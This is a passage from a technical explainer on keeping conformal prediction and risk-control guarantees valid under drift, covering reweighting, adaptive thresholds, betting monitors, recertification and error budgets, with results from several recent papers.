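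The error is the product of the two quantities, so it disappears if either is zero. An operator who calibrates short and long requests separately, each to a 10% miss rate, doesn't need weights because the mixture no longer affects the overall miss rate. Each threshold is then based on fewer cases, but this is the safer repair when there are only a few groups and the operator can name them in advance.

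Estimating the third term, the change in the relation, requires new labels. When refunds move from billing to delivery, the inputs stay the same and every weight stays at 1, so reweighting leaves the threshold unchanged and the miss rate at 22%.

The theorem also requires the operator to estimate the weights on data separate from the calibration cases. Even then, the estimate can fail completely, as it did when Leong tried to restore the coverage of four safety classifiers after a shift. The method was to train a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones and convert its odds into weights, limited to between 0.1 and 10. Its inputs were embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text, and these had between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt. With 300 calibration prompts and a coverage target of 90%, the results for paraphrased harmful prompts were as follows:

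| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

For the last three classifiers, the regression separated old from new prompts perfectly. It assigned each calibration prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to the lower limit of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the correction did nothing. The weights for these three classifiers also collapsed under the two other shifts Leong tested.

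The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign. This measure can show that the threshold rests on too few cases, but not that the weights are right. A better check is to count how many weights are at their limits and to test the regression on prompts it hasn't seen. When Leong randomly split one classifier's ordinary prompts into two groups, with no shift between them, the regression separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data. On held-out prompts, it did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53.

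Leong improved coverage by shortening the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On a shift to known attempts to get around safety rules, Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong measured this improvement on only one type of shift.

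The coverage figures also need careful interpretation. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs, and the theory of input shift doesn't apply. Leong also didn't measure the size of the prediction sets. When there are only two possible answers, a method can reach high coverage by often returning both, which leaves the decision to a person.

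### A drift margin for tool-using agents

An agent that looks up documents and calls tools before it answers can fail at any of these steps. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore treat a complete run as one calibration case. They give each step a risk score, combine these into a score for the run, and let the agent answer only if the run's score is at or below a threshold. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run in which some step failed, and 0 if it intervenes, for example by passing the run to a person.

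To adapt to drift, they give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. A run at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/h), where h controls how quickly the weight falls. They then report a drift margin:

margin = L × D + √(ln(m/δ)/(2n_eff)).

D is the distance between the average features of the current runs and those of the weighted calibration runs. L is an estimate of how much the risk can change per unit of distance. The square-root term accounts for sampling error when the operator chooses among m thresholds, with error probability δ.

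Opoku and Banahene call the result approximate because it assumes that runs with similar features have similar risks. If the features don't reflect a new kind of tool failure, D stays small while the risk rises. L and D are also estimates, while the theorem holds for their true values. Opoku and Banahene advise treating a large margin as a reason to collect new calibration runs or hand more cases to people.

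In their audit, the median margin after a simulated shift was 0.675, compared with a risk target of 0.08, so the bound guaranteed almost nothing. The measured risk was only 0.003, but the system intervened in 97.7% of runs.

Results were similar on a benchmark with real document retrieval and simple scripted tools. After the shift, the risk was 0.229 with a fixed threshold and 0.055 with ToolChain-CRC, which intervened in 86.4% of runs. The paper defines risk as the share of all runs that the system accepted and that contained a failure. Because ToolChain-CRC accepted only 13.6% of runs, about 40% of the runs it accepted contained a failure.

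The theorem doesn't cover this result either. It requires the weighted calibration risk to be below the target by at least the square-root term. With an effective sample size of about 321, ten candidate thresholds and a 10% error probability, that term is 0.085, which is larger than the target itself.

### Giving recent cases more weight

If new labels keep arriving, the operator can weight cases by age and doesn't need to estimate what has changed. Farinhas and colleagues prove a guarantee for weights between 0 and 1 that the operator fixes in advance. If N is the sum of the weights, the rule for misses is to deploy the smallest threshold at which

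(weight of the calibration misses + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ α.

The same rule works for any bounded loss that never increases as the sets grow, with the largest possible loss in place of the 1. For misses, the average risk is at most

α + the sum over i of wᵢ/(N + 1) × dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance that results from swapping case i with the new case. This is the earlier bound on the cost of drift, but with unequal weights.

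The bound is tighter if old cases have small weights, because they probably differ most from the new one. A common choice is the weight ρᵃ, where a is the case's age in labels and ρ is slightly below 1. Farinhas and colleagues derive this formula by balancing a small sum of distances against weights spread over many cases.

Suppose the operator uses the clerk's latest 1,000 labels, and the distribution of requests moves by at most 0.01 a day, or 0.0002 per label. If requests are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the two cases' distributions, which gives these limits:

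| ρ | Effective sample size | Weighted miss rate allowed at calibration | Possible excess over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 1,000 | 9.9% | 20 points |
| 0.998 | 761 | 9.8% | 13.7 points |
| 0.99 | 199 | 9.1% | 4 points |
| 0.95 | 39 | 5.3% | 0.8 points |

Faster decay lowers the possible excess, but it leaves fewer effective cases and requires larger sets. With 199 effective cases, the miss rate of a particular threshold would have a standard deviation of about two percentage points even without drift.

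Unlike likelihood-ratio weights, recency weights can respond to the refund change. With ρ at 0.99, two days of new labels carry 63% of the total weight, compared with 10% if all 1,000 cases count equally. The remaining guarantee is an average one, with an extra term that the operator usually can't measure. The 0.01 a day in the table is an assumption, and the excess grows faster if the true drift is faster.

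### Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès took this further in 2021 with adaptive conformal inference, which needs no assumption about the drift at all. The method keeps a working level αₜ and sets the threshold at the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores. After each outcome, it updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Mₜ).

Mₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working level, which makes the next set larger. A simpler version moves the threshold q directly:

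qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(Mₜ − α).

With a step size η of 0.01 and a target miss rate of 10%, a miss raises the threshold by 0.009 and a covered request lowers it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one request in ten is a miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The total movement of the threshold over T labelled requests is

q_{T+1} − q₁ = η × the sum of (Mₜ − α),

and dividing by ηT gives

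average miss rate − α = (q_{T+1} − q₁)/(ηT).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. Above 1, every category is in the set, so there are no misses and the threshold falls. Below 0, every set is empty, so every request is a miss and the threshold rises. The total movement is therefore at most 1 + η, and

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (1 + η)/(ηT).

This holds for any sequence of requests, even if an adversary chooses them. With η at 0.01 and 50 labels a day, the average is within 10.1 percentage points of the target after 20 days and within one point after 200. A step size of 0.05 brings it within 2.1 points after 20 days, but each miss raises the threshold by 0.045, and the sets vary more from one request to the next.

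The proof does not depend on the model's quality. Atarmla (2026) therefore describes the guarantee as an accounting identity in *The Price of Self-Calibration*. A rule that ignored the content of the requests and returned every category for nine of them, then an empty set for the tenth, would also have an average miss rate of 10%.

### A perfect average with a two-day failure

The update can even cause a failure. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.9 with a step size of 0.01. For 18 days, requests are so easy that the true category's score is always 0. All 900 labelled requests are covered, and each lowers the threshold by 0.001, so the threshold falls to 0. Then the requests become harder, and the true category's score is always 0.9. Each labelled request is now a miss and raises the threshold by 0.009, so the threshold takes 100 misses to return to 0.9.

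The average miss rate over the 20 days is 100 in 1,000, which exactly matches the 10% target. But for the last two days the system missed every request, including the 900 that the clerk didn't label. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would have covered every request. To keep the miss rate near 10%, the adaptive rule shrinks the sets after a long run without misses, so they were too small to cover the hard requests when those arrived.

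Real requests are less extreme, but the adaptive guarantee does not rule this case out. The original certificate applied to each new request, whereas the adaptive guarantee covers only the average over requests already labelled and places no limit on tomorrow's miss rate.

### Other losses and unequal groups

Adaptive risk control replaces the miss indicator with any bounded loss that doesn't increase as the sets grow. After each outcome, the threshold rises by η(Lₜ − α), so a loss of 0.5 moves it less than a complete miss. Zecchin and Simeone's *Localized Adaptive Risk Control* uses a step size proportional to 1/√t. The gap between the average miss rate and the target then shrinks at a rate of 1/√T for any sequence. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the miss rate on a new case also converges to the target, because the threshold gradually stops moving. However, smaller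 steps make the method slower to respond to a late shift.

The average can also hide poor performance on one group. Zecchin and Simeone calibrated a tumour-marking program on images from five collections. The loss was the share of tumour pixels that the program missed. Adaptive risk control met its long-run target by performing well on one collection and poorly on another.

Their alternative lets the threshold depend on the input. After a large loss, the threshold rises most for similar inputs, which spreads the errors more evenly. In a test on electricity demand, this reduced the excess misses at weekends. But the worst-case bound gains a term κB that doesn't shrink with time, where B is the largest possible loss and κ controls how strongly the threshold varies between inputs. With their default κ of 1 and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound permits a gap as large as the entire range, so the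 evidence for the long-run average comes only from the experiments.

### Adjusting with few labels

The simple update works with the clerk's random sample because the labelled requests are representative of the rest. But with some systems, nobody learns whether the system's own answers were right. For example, a safety monitor may classify a prompt itself or pass it to a person, and only the prompts it passes on get labels.

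Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. At each step, their method requests the label with a small fixed probability and otherwise returns a prediction set. It keeps a running score for each of several candidate thresholds. When a label arrives, the method checks which thresholds would have covered it, gives larger rewards for smaller sets, and divides the rewards by the request probability, as in the weighted audit sample. It then chooses thresholds at random, favouring those with high scores.

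Over T requests, with labels for an expected share T^(−1/3) of them, the expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where K is the number of candidate thresholds and β is a level that the operator chooses. Requests passed on for labelling count as misses. For a year of 500 requests a day and 32 thresholds, the method needs about nine labels a day, and the subtracted term is 8.3 percentage points. An operator who wants to guarantee 90% expected coverage has to set β to about 98%, which means larger sets. After only 20 days, the subtracted term would be about 22 points, so the guarantee is of little use in the first weeks. It also requires that the requests don't react to the system's answers, which excludes an attacker who adapts to them.

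In practice the method did better than its bound. Skalse and colleagues compared it with adaptive conformal inference on safety prompts with 14 possible categories. Adaptive conformal inference received every label. With only about 5% of the labels, their method needed somewhat larger sets for the same coverage, but they call the gap surprisingly small. The sets could still be large, averaging three categories on adversarial rewrites of ordinary prompts, where coverage was 72% with β at 0.75 and 64 candidate thresholds.

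### Whether adjustment makes expiry unnecessary

The case for dropping expiry is that a self-adjusting threshold moves the long-run miss rate toward the target without the operator having to detect a shift, work out its cause or decide when to recalibrate. That may be enough when outcomes arrive promptly, errors have minor consequences and the operator has made no promise to any individual user.

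If labels stop arriving, the threshold stays at its last value, and the update gives no sign that the threshold has become unreliable. Drift2Act, by contrast, would hand cases to people as its evidence ran out. If labels arrive two weeks late, each update responds to mistakes made at the threshold used two weeks earlier, so the threshold can keep rising long after it is high enough.

A more serious objection is that the miss rate no longer shows how well the model works. If the classifier's scores became unrelated to the true categories, the miss rate would still return to 10%, but only because the sets had grown too large to use. After the refund change, sets might grow from two categories to ten of the twelve while the reported miss rate looked normal.

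Atarmla calculates how much evidence of a change remains when a monitor adjusts its alarm threshold to keep a constant alarm rate. The update above is the same, with misses in place of alarms. If scores jump permanently by J and the step size is η, there are J/η extra misses in total, to within one. For example, a jump of 0.2 with a step size of 0.01 produces about 20 extra labelled misses. The miss rate then returns to normal, however long the change lasts.

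Slow drift is even harder to see in the miss rate. If scores rise by c per labelled request, the miss rate exceeds its target by c/η, however far the scores have already risen. Suppose the true category's score rises by 0.0001 per label. After 100 days, it has risen by 0.5, half the range, but the miss rate has stayed at about 11%. That is below the original allowance of 11.9%, so the betting monitor should not raise an alarm. The threshold fails to keep up only if c is at least η(1 − α), or 0.009 per label here, and then nearly every request becomes a miss.

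In one simulated run, a sudden jump of four standard deviations raised the recent alarm rate from 10% to a peak of 26%, while a gradual change twice as large never raised it above 14%. All of Atarmla's experiments are simulations, but the absorption of slow drift follows from the sum of the updates, so it doesn't depend on the simulated data.

A harmless change can also hide part of a fault in the scores. Suppose the operator treats changes of up to v a day, in either direction, as harmless. If requests become easier at a rate of v while the model deteriorates at 2v, the scores rise at v, just as they could under a harmless change. Atarmla proves that no test of the scores can reliably detect such a fault without also raising too many false alarms about changes the operator meant to tolerate. This is a worst case, since it requires a harmless change that happens to offset part of the fault.

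An operator can recover some of the lost evidence by monitoring the threshold and the average set size as well as the miss rate. In the slow-drift example, the threshold's rise of 0.5 is easier to see than the extra misses. Tests of the miss rate also need recalibrating. Each miss makes the next one less likely, so the average over a window varies less than it would if misses were independent. For windows of 800 cases in Atarmla's simulations, the true standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points, while the usual binomial formula gives 1.06. When drift added 1.2 points to the alarm rate, a detector based on the correct figure found it in all 40 runs, and one based on the binomial formula found it in none.

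The threshold can also be adjusted without losing the old certificate, provided it never falls below its certified value. The sets are then at least as large as the certified ones, so the miss rate stays within the allowance as long as the original conditions hold. If the conditions fail, the threshold can still rise. The upper half of the long-run bound also still holds, because the floor can only raise the threshold. This floor would have prevented the two-day failure above, but it also keeps the sets from ever becoming smaller than the certified ones.

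But the floor doesn't protect users during a sudden change. The 20 extra labelled misses after a jump of 0.2 correspond to about 200 across all requests, and the sets stay larger afterwards. The operator still has to decide in advance how large the sets can get before the system is no longer worth running.

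## Issuing a new certificate

A corrected threshold can keep the system running for a few weeks, but the operator needs fresh labels to replace the old certificate. They have to decide how many requests to label, which requests to use, and how much of the error budget to allocate to the new certificate.

### How many labels

The Beta formula depends only on the number of labels, the target level and the confidence, so the operator can choose a sample size before labelling anything. At 97.5% confidence, the allowances are as follows:

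| Labels | α = 0.05 | α = 0.08 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9% | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| 200 | 8.4% | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| 400 | 7.3% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.0% | 9.2% | 11.3% |
| 5,000 | 5.6% | 8.8% | 10.8% |

The spreadsheet formula for each entry is BETA.INV(0.975, a, n + 1 − a), where n is the number of labels and a is α(n + 1) rounded down.

The operator can therefore get an allowance near 12% with 1,000 labels at α = 0.10 or with 200 at α = 0.08. At 50 labels a day, collecting 1,000 takes 20 days and collecting 200 takes four. The lower α produces larger prediction sets, because the system aims to miss 8% of requests instead of 10%. The size of the sets also varies more between calibration draws when the sample is small. With 200 labels at α = 0.08, the true miss rate is between 4.6% and 12.1% in 95% of draws, compared with 8.2% to 11.9% for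 1,000 labels at α = 0.10. If the operator's threshold misses only 5%, the certificate is valid but the sets are much larger than necessary.

If the risk limit is 15%, about 160 labels at α = 0.10 are enough to bring the allowance below it. But the monitor tests against the allowance, so a looser allowance delays the next alarm. With 200 labels at α = 0.10, the allowance is 14.4%, and the ideal delay in detecting a rise in risk to 20% is about 320 labels instead of 140. The operator would save 800 labels now but use some of them later because detection would be slower.

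### Which requests to use

The most recent 1,000 labels may include many from before the change. Calibration holds the average miss rate of the whole sample near 10%, so if a share c of it is old,

miss rate on new requests ≈ 10% + c × (miss rate on new requests − miss rate on old requests),

with both rates measured at the new threshold. Suppose half the sample is old, and the new threshold misses 5% of old requests and 15% of new ones. The average is 10%, but the old requests are gone, so the system now misses 15% despite a certified limit of 11.9%. If only a tenth of the sample were old and the gap were the same, the miss rate would be about 11%.

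The log records when a system update happened. Drift in the outside world sets off the alarm some time after it begins, and estimates of when it began have no guarantee. After a sudden change, the simplest safe rule is to start the new calibration data with the first request after the alarm. This wastes a few days of labels, but it also leaves out the labels that led to the alarm, which tend to contain unusually many misses.

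The 200 labels from the audit aren't fresh either, because the operator used them to decide whether to recalibrate. Reusing them to set the threshold would often make it too high, since the operator recalibrates only if the audit finds many misses. But if the operator also used the audit to choose between two models, the chosen model's scores may look better than they are, and the threshold could be too low.

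Gradual drift creates a different problem, because the sample ages while the clerk is collecting it. Suppose the distribution of requests moves by at most 0.001 a day. At 50 labels a day, 1,000 labels are on average ten days old by the time the sample is complete, which could add a percentage point to the miss rate:

| Labels | Allowance | Possible increase from ageing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
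| 400 | 13.1% | 0.4 points | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 11.9% | 1 point | 12.9% |
| 2,000 | 11.3% | 2 points | 13.3% |
| 5,000 | 10.8% | 5 points | 15.8% |

At this rate of drift, waiting for 2,000 labels would do more harm than good. Labelling 1,000 recent requests in three days with extra staff would reduce the possible increase to about 0.15 points.

The operator also has to choose the window before seeing what threshold it gives. If they calibrate on several windows and deploy the lowest threshold because it gives the smallest sets, that threshold is likely to come from a window with unusually easy requests. Dubey and Huo simulated this kind of selection with equally good candidate systems, each with its own calibration scores and a target miss rate of 10%. The selected system's average miss rate was 12.5% with 5 candidates, 14.2% with 20 and 15.9% with 100. When they recalibrated the selected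 system on fresh data, the rate was about 10% in every case. Overlapping windows share many of their labels, so the bias would be smaller but in the same direction.

### Letting the data determine the window

Instead of fixing the window, an operator can let it grow until a test detects a change. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose a method of this kind called DriftOCP:

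1. Keep the threshold fixed during a round. The first round lasts 3 cases, the next 9, then 27, and so on.
2. After each outcome, look at every stretch of the current round that ends with the latest case. Compare the number of covered cases with the expected number, and divide the difference by the square root of the stretch's length.
3. If the result is too large for any stretch, declare a change and start again with a round of 3 cases, keeping the current threshold until that round ends.
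4. If the round ends without a change, use its scores to set the threshold for the next round.

Looking at every stretch matters because a period with too many misses can cancel out an earlier one with too few.

Coverage should stay close to its target at every step, so Liang and colleagues add up the absolute gaps between the target and the actual coverage given the past data. A method that alternates between full and empty sets can meet the target on average, but its total gap is large. Liang and colleagues prove that with N sudden changes in T cases, DriftOCP's total gap grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. No method that sets its threshold from past scores alone can do substantially better in the worst case. The proof assumes independent cases, a label for every case, and a scoring rule trained on separate data.

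This does not certify any particular threshold. The first thresholds after a restart come from 3, 9 and 27 cases, which are too few for a useful allowance. The theorem's detection level is also too high to be practical. For a round that starts at the 10,000th label, it is 24 × √ln(40,000), or about 78. Even if every request were a miss, the test would need about 7,500 labels to reach that level, which would take the clerk 150 days. An operator could choose a lower level by simulation, but the theorem would no longer apply. The test also restarts when coverage is too high, which keeps the sets small but means that a restart doesn't necessarily indicate harm.

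Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, address a related question: how much data an operator should collect after an alarm before retraining a model. Retraining too early can fit the model to noise, while waiting keeps the old model in use. Their test, CALIPER, is for time series such as sensor readings, and it needs neither labels nor the model itself:

1. Find earlier moments since the alarm when the readings were similar to the present ones.
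2. Predict the next reading from what followed those moments, giving more weight to closer matches. Do this several times, with an increasingly strong preference for close matches.
3. Add up the prediction errors over time, separately for each strength of preference.
4. Retrain once there are enough close matches and the total error never rises as the preference gets stronger.

The reasoning is that many physical systems develop in similar ways from similar states. If closer matches don't give better predictions, the data may not yet be dense enough to show the pattern.

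Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 cases after each alarm. CALIPER's errors were usually close to those of the best fixed size, and that size varied widely between datasets. For a simple neural network, 512 cases worked best on data from a simulated chemical plant and worst on motion-capture data.

CALIPER would not help with the request classifier, because one customer's request doesn't follow from the previous customer's. Even for sensor data, passing the test doesn't bound the retrained model's error. The operator can use CALIPER to decide when to retrain, but then needs a separate calibration sample for the new model. The table of allowances gives the size of that sample.

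### A fresh audit for every batch

An operator can also certify each batch of cases with a random sample from the same batch. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) does this for power grids. Grid operators need to know whether the loss of any one line would overload another. Fully simulating every possible loss is slow, so they use a quick approximation to decide which simulations to skip. The approximation can become unreliable when new control software runs the grid in unfamiliar ways.

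For each operating state of the grid, the method works as follows:

1. Compute a quick danger score for every possible line loss.
2. Run the full simulation on a random sample of them.
3. Raise the skip threshold step by step, as long as an upper confidence bound on the share of overloads below it stays within the limit.
4. Simulate every line loss above the threshold, and skip the unsampled ones below it.

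The sample comes from the cases the operator wants to certify, so the guarantee doesn't require current cases to resemble past ones. A poor danger score leads to more simulations but doesn't invalidate the bound.

In a test on a simulated grid with 1,354 connection points, Manoharan set the limit at 15% with 90% confidence. After a change in how the grid was run, 67.1% of the line losses skipped under an old threshold would have caused an overload. With fresh audits, the figure was 1.1%, and the method ran 47% of the full simulations, though another table in the paper gives 23%. On a smaller grid, new control software raised the old threshold's rate to 16.6%, compared with 4.3% for the audited method. The audited method ran 84% of the simulations there because the danger score had become less reliable.

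The audit can be smallest when it finds no overloads. It then needs at least ln δ/ln(1 − α) skipped cases, rounded up, where δ is the error probability and α is the limit. At 90% confidence, this is 15 cases for a limit of 15%, 22 for 10% and 45 for 5%.

The request classifier's operator could certify each day separately in this way, but only with much larger sets. To show with 97.5% confidence that a threshold misses at most 11.9% of the day's requests, the operator could allow at most one miss among the clerk's 50 labels. A threshold chosen by this rule would miss about 4% of requests on average. The company would also have to hold back its answers until the clerk had finished labeling. That takes two and a half hours at three minutes per label, whereas one of Manoharan's simulations takes about 12 milliseconds.

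For the request classifier, the most practical choice is therefore a block of 1,000 requests received after the alarm. The operator should fix the block's size in advance and keep the protective measures in place until the block is complete. Daily audits make more sense when checking a case takes little work and the system changes too often for any threshold to last.

### How errors add up over many certificates

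Every certificate has some chance of being wrong. If an operator issues 100 certificates, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Even monthly recalibration at 97.5% confidence gives a 26% chance of at least one wrong certificate in a year.

Dubey and Huo solve this by setting one calibration budget, δ_cal, for the whole life of the system. If the operator knows the maximum number of certificates, each can get an equal share. Otherwise, the r-th certificate can get a share of 6/(π²r²), the same schedule that works for repeated tests. Smaller shares lead to larger allowances. With a total budget of 2.5%, 1,000 labels and α = 0.10, the allowances are:

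| Certificate | Error probability | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| One of ten with equal shares | 0.25% | 12.8% |
| First on the open-ended schedule | 1.5% | 12.1% |
| Tenth on the open-ended schedule | 0.015% | 13.7% |

An operator with ten equal shares could bring the allowance back to about 11.9% by using 2,100 labels each time or lowering α to 0.092.

The request classifier's first certificate used the entire 2.5%, so a second one at the same confidence raises the total false-alarm budget from 5% to 7.5%. An operator who expects to recalibrate should therefore divide the budget before issuing the first certificate.

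### Dubey and Huo's protocol

Dubey and Huo combine this budget with the betting monitor. Their protocol lets an operator change the model, the documents it draws on, the scoring rule or the threshold any number of times:

1. Choose the next system, the size of its calibration sample and its share of the error budget. The operator can use everything they have learned so far, including the monitor's current wealth.
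2. Only then collect a fresh labelled sample, which nobody has used to build or choose the system.
3. Compute the threshold and the allowance. Charge the certificate's share to the budget, even if the operator decides not to use the result.
4. Deploy the system. Before each request arrives, fix the threshold, allowance and bet that will apply to it.
5. Carry the wealth over from the previous system, and raise an alarm when it reaches 1/δ_e, where δ_e is the part of the false-alarm budget reserved for the bets.

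Because of the order of the first two steps, the operator can compare any number of models beforehand without using any of the error budget. The operator does not use the new sample in the comparison, so the sample is not biased in favour of the chosen model.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ_e + δ_cal, however many times the operator changes the system. An alarm is false if no deployed system's risk has drifted above its allowance.

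The proof treats wrong certificates and unlucky bets separately. The expected number of wrong certificates is at most the sum of their error probabilities, which is at most δ_cal. The chance of at least one wrong certificate can't exceed this expected number, so it is also at most δ_cal. This argument doesn't require the certificates to be independent or their number to be known in advance.

A second, hypothetical gambler makes the same bets as the monitor but loses everything as soon as the operator deploys a system with a wrong certificate. The gambler is hypothetical because nobody knows which certificates are wrong. As long as every deployed system's certificate is right and the risk stays within each allowance, no bet has an expected profit. Losing everything can only reduce the gambler's wealth. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ_e is therefore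 at most δ_e.

If no certificate is wrong, the two gamblers always have the same wealth. A false alarm therefore requires either a wrong certificate or the imaginary gambler's wealth reaching 1/δ_e, so its probability is at most δ_e + δ_cal.

### What breaks the guarantee

Dubey and Huo list five ways to lose this protection:

- Choosing a system with the same labelled sample that certifies it.
- Installing a new model behind a threshold calibrated for the old one.
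- Using a request or its outcome to choose the threshold, allowance or bet for that same request.
- Trying several calibrations without charging each one to the budget.
- Resetting the wealth without setting aside part of δ_e for the new start.

In a simulation of the third mistake, a monitor that set its allowance after seeing the outcome raised false alarms in 15% of runs, although the limit was 5%.

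Some of these actions are valid if the operator allocates part of the error budget to them. To choose among five systems after seeing their calibration results, the operator can name all five in advance and give each a share of the budget. To restart the wealth, they can divide δ_e among the restarts.

After a real alarm, the operator needs to restart the monitor with a separate share of δ_e, because the wealth is already above its alarm level and can't be used to detect a second failure. Splitting a δ_e of 2.5% equally between two periods raises the alarm level in each from 40 to 80. For a miss rate of 20%, this adds only about 26 labels to the ideal delay.

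Restarting at the higher alarm level can also be worthwhile at a planned update. Ten good days of constant betting can reduce the wealth so much that a later shift takes 800 labels to detect, as calculated earlier. A shift soon after a restart would ideally take about 165. Dubey and Huo keep the wealth by default, which avoids raising the alarm level and preserves any evidence of rising risk from before the update.

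### Tests of the protocol

In one simulation, Dubey and Huo changed a system 100 times, with 100 requests between changes and a total budget of 10%. No risk ever drifted above a correctly certified allowance. When the certificates split the calibration budget equally, 4.9% of runs had a false alarm or a wrong certificate. When every certificate got the full 5% calibration budget, 99.2% of runs did. Nearly all of those failures came from wrong certificates, since the monitor raised false alarms in at most 2.6% of runs.

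Dubey and Huo tested the monitor, but not repeated certification, by replaying a real language model's scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, scored the ten options of each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. After 500 questions, each run switched to questions from a single subject. A separate audit classified the shift as harmful if the miss rate was clearly above the allowance, and as benign if it was clearly within it. The monitor raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 with a benign shift or no shift. In 86% of the harmful runs, the alarm came by question 1,500. Another 18 runs, which the audit could not classify, had no alarms.

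Dubey and Huo repeated the test on 150 philosophy questions that they had not used before. The miss rate averaged about 40%, well above the allowances of 8% to 20%. The alarm went off in all 30 shifted runs, with a median delay of 149 questions, and in none of the 30 matching runs without a shift.

These results come from stored scores rather than a live service. Each run drew repeatedly from small fixed pools, such as 30 questions for the new subject, so the audited miss rates apply to those pools and not to the subject as a whole. The prediction sets were also too large to be of much use, averaging 8.6 of the ten options without a shift. The replays are good evidence that the monitor can separate large harmful shifts from harmless ones, but weak evidence about how a useful question-answering system would perform.

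Only one experiment changed a real model during a run. In this swap, mentioned at the beginning, Dubey and Huo replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's miss rate was 0.089 with fresh calibration and 0.154 with a threshold from the larger model's scores. The higher rate exceeds the 0.10 target but is below the allowance, which was 0.175 because the calibration sample had only 100 questions. A monitor testing against that allowance would therefore probably not raise an alarm. The new model needs its own calibration even if it is monitored, especially when the allowance is this loose.

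They also tested whether carrying the wealth across a change of model causes false alarms. When they targeted a miss rate equal to the allowance, 2.5% of runs led to an alarm in one version of the test and 1.5% in the other, both within the 5% budget.

In other runs, the questions shifted to philosophy, and the operator replaced the model when wealth reached a tenth of the alarm level, or halfway through the run at the latest. The monitor still raised an alarm after the replacement in 92.5% to 95.5% of runs. The new certificate couldn't correct for the drift because its calibration questions came from biology and history, the original subjects, and didn't represent the questions the new model received.

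None of the experiments changed the documents or the search method, although the theorem covers both.

### Letting the calibration sample grow

The clerk keeps producing labels after the new certificate starts, and the operator may want to use them to improve the threshold. Under Dubey and Huo's protocol, each new threshold normally needs its own certificate and its own share of the budget. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, show how to cover all the thresholds with a single error probability.

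Their rule is to deploy the smallest threshold whose miss rate on the n labels so far is at most α − γₙ. For target levels up to 0.5, the safety margin is

γₙ = 1.44 × √(α(1 − α)hₙ/n), where hₙ = 2 ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)).

Here δ is the error probability, and m is a sample size that the operator fixes in advance. Once n reaches m, the margin shrinks as labels accumulate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence has a true miss rate of at most α. The method also works for other bounded losses that never increase as the sets grow.

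This protection makes the sets larger. With 1,000 labels, α = 0.10 and 97.5% confidence, the rules compare as follows:

| Guarantee | Calibration misses allowed |
|---|---|
| Miss rate of at most 10% on average over calibration draws | 99 |
| Miss rate of at most 10% for this one threshold | 81 |
| The same for every threshold from 1,000 labels onwards | 72 |
| The same for every threshold, with useful sets as early as possible | 63 |

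The last option can produce useful sets from the 79th label onward. The third raises the allowed share of misses from 7.2% at 1,000 labels to 8.8% at 10,000, so its sets gradually shrink. Hultberg and colleagues prove that no margin of this kind can shrink at a faster rate and still protect every threshold.

The guarantee assumes that all the labels and the new requests are independent draws from one distribution, or that the operator knows exactly how their distributions differ. The method doesn't test this assumption. If refunds move to delivery after 5,000 labels, the old requests remain in the sample, and 20 days later the new ones make up only a sixth of it. The threshold responds more slowly when the operator has already collected more labels.

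A growing sample therefore still needs a separate monitor. Dubey and Huo's rules allow a threshold to change without using more of the error budget if the original certificate covers the change. The whole sequence of thresholds could count as one certificate with an allowance of 0.10, though neither paper tests this combination. If the monitor raised an alarm and the audit confirmed the harm, the operator would have to start again with an empty sample and a new share of the error budget.

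## Setting expiry conditions before deployment

A new certificate goes out of date just as the old one did, so the operator should decide in advance when to stop relying on it. An expiry condition ends that reliance even when there are no labels showing harm, which an alarm would need. This matters when harm is slow, hidden or unmeasured.

### The burden of proof

An alarm rule keeps the certificate until labels show that the risk is too high. A lapse rule ends it unless recent labels show that the risk is below the limit, r_max. The two rules differ most when there is little evidence. If the clerk leaves and nobody labels any requests for two months, an alarm rule keeps the certificate throughout, while a lapse rule ends it at the next check.

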